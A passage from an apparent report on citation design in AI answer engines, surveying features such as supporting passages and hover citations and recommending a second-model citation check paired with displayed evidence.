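- **Clarifying questions.** Zheng and colleagues point to OpenAI's help page for deep research and Anthropic's developer documentation as examples of assistants that ask questions before answering.
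- **Supporting passages.** Irons and colleagues report that Elicit, a tool for researchers, displays passages that match its answers. They describe Perplexity and Google as linking to the full page.
- **Matching lists.** In July 2026 Perplexity's API credited every source it displayed, as YouChat had in 2024.
- **Hover citations.** Copilot had these during the 2024 sessions, so they aren't a response to the study.

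None of this shows that a company made a change because of the audit, and the overall picture is less encouraging than the list. Ouyang and Narechania examined 1,517 references in nine AI systems and concluded that current designs often treat references as "static decorations" rather than tools for checking an answer.

*PaperTrail* (2026) describes a research prototype that goes further. Its interface splits an answer into separate claims and matches each one with evidence from the source papers. This is close to the recommendation to mark exactly what each citation covers.

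A company that can take on only one project should probably combine the citation check with supporting passages. To check a citation properly, the second model has to find the text that supports the statement, so the engine can show users that text with little extra work. Users then have a good chance of spotting the second model's mistakes without opening the cited page.
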